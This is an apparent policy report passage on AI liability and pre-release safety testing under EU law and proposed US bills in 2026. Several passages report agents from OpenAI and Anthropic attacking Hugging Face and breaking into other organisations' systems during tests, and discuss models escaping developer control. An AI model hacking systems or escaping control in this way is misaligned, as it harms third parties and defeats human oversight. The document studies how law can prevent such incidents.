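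The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, so the Commission was asking about both assessment and misuse prevention.

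Virkkunen warned that competition might lead companies to sell products they haven't tested enough. She said advanced models have become harder to evaluate, and that evaluators need expertise and enough time. The Commission sent companies guidance on external evaluation along with its questions. That guidance could help with time shortages like the UK AI Security Institute's, which ran out of time to test Astra.

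The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, as well as products that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other products. For the scribe in Dublin, the AI Office would supervise the developer and an Irish authority would supervise the software firm. If the scribe's notes contained a made-up diagnosis, the two authorities would have to share evidence to find out whether the fault lay in the model or the product.

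The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission used a separate law on online services to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop "nudification" apps from spreading. Here the EU is regulating an application and its distributors, as Germany, France and Italy wanted in 2023. This approach is reasonable for a product with hardly any legitimate use.

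### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The Commission faced a hard first case in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

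Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Virkkunen also maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

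The exemption makes sense because researchers need to experiment before they know whether they have a product. It fits OpenAI's internal research model fairly well, because the company never meant to release it. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well if that model was already on sale in the EU. The Commission could also cite its guidelines, which treat a model as on the market when a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others. That might cover a model that writes a company's software, but the argument is weaker for one that is only being tested.

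If the lawyers are right, the Act leaves a gap before release, when only the developer can act. A hospital can't assess a model it never receives, and a duty that starts at release comes too late for a break-in during testing. The official's reading would partly close this gap by making the developer responsible for the effects of an escape. Even then, the duties would apply only once the harm had reached the EU, so it's unclear whether they could require safe testing beforehand.

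### The withdrawn liability directive

The AI Act lets authorities punish companies, but it doesn't set out when an injured person can claim compensation. On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused what the system did, unless the company showed otherwise. A patient who couldn't inspect the scribe or its model would have had less to prove.

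Members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether the AI liability directive was needed. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called it "profoundly unnecessary" and said many stakeholders had told her that the Commission should withdraw it because existing law covered every known case. Axel Voss, the conservative steering it through Parliament, argued that it would make rules consistent across Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 for lack of agreement. Claims that depend on a company's fault therefore fall under each country's own law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

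CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticised the withdrawal, arguing that AI systems are so complex and opaque that victims struggle to use existing liability rules. Longer supply chains make this harder. A patient harmed by a wrong dose may not know whether the speech recognition, the language model, the template or the doctor caused it, and each company holds only part of the evidence.

A newer law on defective products fills some of the gap. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, according to Chambers' *The EU’s Approach to AI Liability*. The directive covers software and AI systems, and an injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. The patient could sue the software firm, and also the developer if the model was a defective component. Courts can order disclosure and, in some difficult cases, presume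 that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

For physical injuries, this weakens the case for reviving the withdrawn directive. It does less for people who suffer other harms, such as a job applicant whom an AI system rejects because of her ethnicity. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues for reform to help these people in *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, because claims over discrimination, damaged reputations and automated decisions are usually small and hard to prove. It also warns that differing national rules burden small firms more than companies with large legal departments. A software firm that sells its scribe in several EU countries would have to learn each country's rules on fault, while the developer of its model could more easily afford the lawyers.

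## Liability proposals in the United States

The EU requires some developers to assess their models, and its product law lets injured people sue. The United States had no comparable federal AI law in 2026, and its politicians argued about who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Liability also affects who tests, because a company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to look for its causes beforehand.

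### The least-cost avoider

Under the least-cost-avoider principle, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 products share a flaw in their foundation model. The developer could repair the model for $2 million, or each downstream firm could add its own filter for $20,000, a total of $20 million. The developer can prevent the harm at a tenth of the cost, so under the principle, the developer pays.

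Holding downstream firms liable for a flaw in a foundation model could leave the flaw unaddressed. Suppose it would cause $10 million of harm, spread evenly across 1,000 products. The developer could repair it for $2 million, while a filter would cost $20,000 per product. A liable developer would make the repair, but a liable downstream firm would rather pay $10,000 in damages than buy the filter. At these prices, the developer would act whenever the total harm exceeded $2 million, while downstream firms would act only if it exceeded $20 million.

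If fewer than 100 products shared the flaw, the filters would cost less than $2 million in total, and the downstream firms could prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer. The 1,000 firms could also each pay the developer $2,000 to repair the model, regardless of who was legally liable. But firms would receive the repaired model even if they didn't contribute, so many would wait for the others to pay.

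When a flaw arises in one hospital's setup, the hospital is better placed than the developer to fix it. Suppose a hospital edits its AI scribe's note template and accidentally removes the field for allergies. Its staff could restore the field in an afternoon. The developer would first have to learn how that hospital works, and the fix would not benefit any other customer.

The principle is harder to apply before anyone knows where a flaw comes from. A hospital that finds wrong drug names in its notes can't tell whether 999 other products have the same problem. The cost of finding a flaw therefore matters as well as the cost of repairing it, which again favours making the developer responsible when the flaw is shared. The principle suits harms that one party can prevent alone. When both companies need to take precautions, as in Laufer and colleagues' game, placing the whole cost on one can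 discourage the other from taking them.

A person who misuses a model could prevent the harm simply by not misusing it, but courts can seldom make an anonymous hacker pay damages. When they can't, the loss must fall on the developer, the company whose product the hacker used, or the victim.

### Federal proposals in 2026

After the AI break-ins of that summer, Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

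The negotiators also discussed how to check that developers met the duty. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described who would run the tests as the main dispute. None of these senators proposed leaving the tests to downstream users such as hospitals or software firms.

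Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy concentrated on who pays after a hacking incident. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would cover both the developers of AI agents and the operators who run them. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives the main terms:

- **Operators** would be liable under the existing federal hacking law if they knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss.
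- **Developers** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

The bill doesn't require any particular test, but under its "had reason to know" standard, a developer that skipped testing could still be liable if a careful one would have discovered the danger. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing.

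The rule for operators is less clear, since an agent has no legal state of mind that could be reckless. Hawley said users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. On that reading, a hospital would have to consider which systems its agent could reach, but would not be liable for every hidden fault in the model.

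The Trump administration favoured liability under existing law over new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks as supporters of this approach. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October his new AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm, but did not say what would happen to those that didn't.

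In March, the White House had asked Congress to limit developers' exposure. Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) describes a proposal to shield developers from state penalties when third parties use their models unlawfully. The two positions can be reconciled, since a developer could be liable for a defective model but not for a customer's crime. But this protection would weaken developers' incentive to prevent misuse, the one responsibility they would keep if safety assessment were left to downstream users.

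Two other proposals came from a House Democrat and from Anthropic. On 7 October the Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026). The draft may be Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would let victims of hacking sue both developers and operators of agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

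Anthropic's draft bill is mainly about testing. It would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. A small software firm would have no duties under those limits.

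Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Baker Botts points out that none of the recently disclosed incidents had caused harm on that scale. But the test concerns future risk, so a small incident could still be evidence that a model was dangerous enough to block.

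Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican representative Jay Obernolte (AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would apply even before a model is released, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and when the EU's rules may not apply.

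| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Harm | Assessment before release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear weapons | Expected, but senators disagreed about who would test | Not law; no consensus |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | Not directly; developers would need reasonable safeguards | Announced on 1 October; not law |
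| Trump administration's approach | Mainly developers, under existing law | Whatever existing law covers | No | A policy, not a bill |
| House draft of October | Developers | Harm from AI systems | No; its aim is to ease lawsuits | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Yes, with outside evaluators | Circulating in Congress; not law |
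| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Mainly catastrophic risk | Yes, with independent audits | Introduced in June; not law |

On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on a federal bill. The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump can veto new rules, and he said in September that existing powers were enough.

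### Contracts that move the cost to customers

While senators discussed making developers pay, one large AI provider updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm describes those customers as stuck between the contract and Congress. If the Hawley–Murphy bill became law, a hospital group could face a claim as the operator of an agent and have no way under its contract to recover the money from the developer.

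A hospital might accept such a clause in exchange for a lower price if it could estimate the risk. But Gao and colleagues found that many downstream practitioners had poor documentation and no suitable benchmarks, so the hospital may be accepting a risk it can't estimate.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would direct most claims back to developers. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue over faulty designs or missing warnings. A deployer could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it (FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*). A deployer could also ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*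 (2025). A patient would therefore not lose compensation merely because the developer was bankrupt or unavailable.

A draft bill that Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would go further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), a deployer who substantially modified a product would count as its developer, and courts would not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

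Blackburn's draft also includes joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any company that contributed to the harm. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 80% at fault and the small software firm 20%. The patient could collect the whole sum from the developer without pursuing both companies, and the developer could then try to recover $200,000 from the firm. But if the developer had no money, the firm could have to pay the full $1 million despite being only 20% at fault.

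### The RISE Act and professional users

Another 2025 bill would shift the cost of some AI errors from developers to the professionals who use their products. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, from Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from civil claims over an AI product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and design specification, and document the model's known limitations. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill had not become law by December 2026.

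This proposal comes closest among those in the US to leaving safety assessment to downstream users. Its rationale is that a professional has training, owes duties to the client and chooses whether to rely on the tool. For example, a doctor can notice that a draft lists warfarin as a current medication for a patient who said he had stopped taking it. The required documents would also help hospitals and software firms.

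The least-cost-avoider principle supports the bill for mistakes like that one, but not for a fault in every copy of the model. If doctors across many hospitals spent one extra minute checking each draft note for such a fault, 10,000 notes a day would take them about 167 extra hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $6 million a year, compared with $2 million for the developer's repair in the earlier example. The extra cost may be smaller, since doctors have to read the notes anyway. But the developer would have less reason to pay for the repair if it could not be sued for ordinary carelessness.

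The bill would not protect OpenAI in a case like *Raine*, because a teenager using ChatGPT at home isn't a professional serving a client. Developers would remain most exposed to liability where users are least able to assess the product, which is more sensible than making downstream users bear every loss.

### State laws that keep assessment with developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, already requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce those risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties for breaches without waiting for an injured person to sue.

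The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies powers to check their claims. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois, where the law is SB 315.

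SB 53 requires developers to publish documents but leaves them open to lawsuits, while the RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits if they publish. A company could meet the RISE Act's terms by honestly documenting a serious fault and then leaving doctors to deal with it.

The California approach also has limits. Developers choose their own tests, so one with a weak framework could report only on easy questions. *Trust but Verify* says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A scribe that makes 50 dangerous errors a day in separate hospitals would not meet that definition.

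Federal law could override these state rules. The Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. AP reported in December that lawmakers had not settled whether to override state laws. The effect on safety assessment would depend on what replaced them. Anthropic's draft would substitute national testing duties, but if Congress overrode the state rules and relied only on lawsuits, it would remove an existing duty to assess.

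### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

Most of these proposals begin with a type of company. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, begins with the decisions that led to the harm. He published his framework in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, and The Brighter Side's *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* summarises it. Hilbert divides human choices into five layers:

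1. **Objective:** what the system should optimise, such as accurate predictions or completed tasks.
2. **Training and alignment:** the data, design and feedback that shape its behaviour.
3. **Deployment:** its audience, purpose, permissions and safeguards.
4. **Instructions:** what the user asks for, including attempts to manipulate the system.
5. **Ongoing care:** monitoring after launch and the response to problems.

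At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. Suppose an AI scribe adds a diabetes diagnosis to a healthy patient's notes. Investigators might find that the developer had rewarded summaries for looking complete, that the software firm had removed a warning about uncertain diagnoses, that the doctor had signed without reading, and that the hospital had ignored two earlier complaints. Each decision could have contributed, and one party's carelessness doesn't excuse the others. Hilbert doesn't claim that his questions yield exact percentages of fault, which courts would still have to judge from the evidence.

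The framework fits the supply chain better than a rule that always holds one party responsible. The developer usually makes the choices in the first two layers, the software firm, hospital and doctor make many of those in the third and fourth, and several of these parties share the fifth. If all assessment moved downstream, the people checking the product would know least about the first two layers. Hilbert's method can assign responsibility after an injury, but someone still has to test the effects of those choices beforehand.

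### Can lawsuits replace testing?

Hawley told a Senate hearing on 30 September that developers would take more care in training their agents if they knew they would be liable for what the agents did. Developers know more about their own models than regulators do. Unlike a list of required tests, liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge to address dangers that no regulator has listed.

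The incentive is weaker when victims can't prove what caused the harm. In an ordinary US civil case, the claimant has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose doctors working without a scribe make ten serious dose errors in 10,000 notes, and doctors using one make 15. The scribe adds five errors, or a third of the total. If nobody kept the recordings and drafts, each of the 15 patients can show only a one-in-three chance that the scribe caused the error. All 15 could lose, and the companies would pay nothing for the five errors their product added. If doctors using the scribe made 25 errors instead, the chance would be 60%, all 25 patients could win, and the companies would pay for ten errors that would have happened anyway.

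Good records would solve part of this problem, because the recording and the draft can show where an error entered the notes. Hilbert suggests that when a foreseeable harm occurs, courts could presume that the company was careless unless it shows that it took adequate care. A developer could use its safety tests to rebut that presumption, which would give it a reason to run them and keep the results.

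Criminal liability is also difficult to apply to hacking by agents, because it usually depends on someone's state of mind, and in several of the 2026 incidents no person intended the attack. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) describes a discussion whose speakers warned against treating an agent's unlawful act as proof of its developer's criminal intent. They also expected liability to be harder to establish when several parties had modified an open model.

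Liability also deters less when the harm is larger than the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million. A $50 million test that would reliably prevent the disaster would save society far more than it costs, but the developer would be spending five times its expected loss. A small downstream firm can pay much less, which is another reason not to leave it with the whole cost of severe misuse.

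Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap by moving some of the cost to insurers. The panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, a US law under which nuclear operators carry private insurance and share the cost of a serious accident through a common fund. An AI insurer could charge lower premiums to developers with good test results, which would reward them for assessing safety before anyone was hurt. But the insurer would need reliable test results to set those premiums. If it insured hundreds of products built on the same model, a single flaw could also lead to claims from all of them at once.

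Lawsuits are slow, too. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their case was still under way more than a year later, by which time OpenAI had released several new models. A court may eventually explain what a careful developer should have done with an older model, but developers have to decide what to test long before then. Eastland reports few precedents on how careful companies must be with AI agents, so a developer trying to avoid liability may not know which precautions a court would consider sufficient.

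Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked senators at the September hearing to get companies and the government to publish more about models' capabilities, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehaved (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A hospital could use that information to choose an AI scribe without waiting for another hospital's patient to win a lawsuit.
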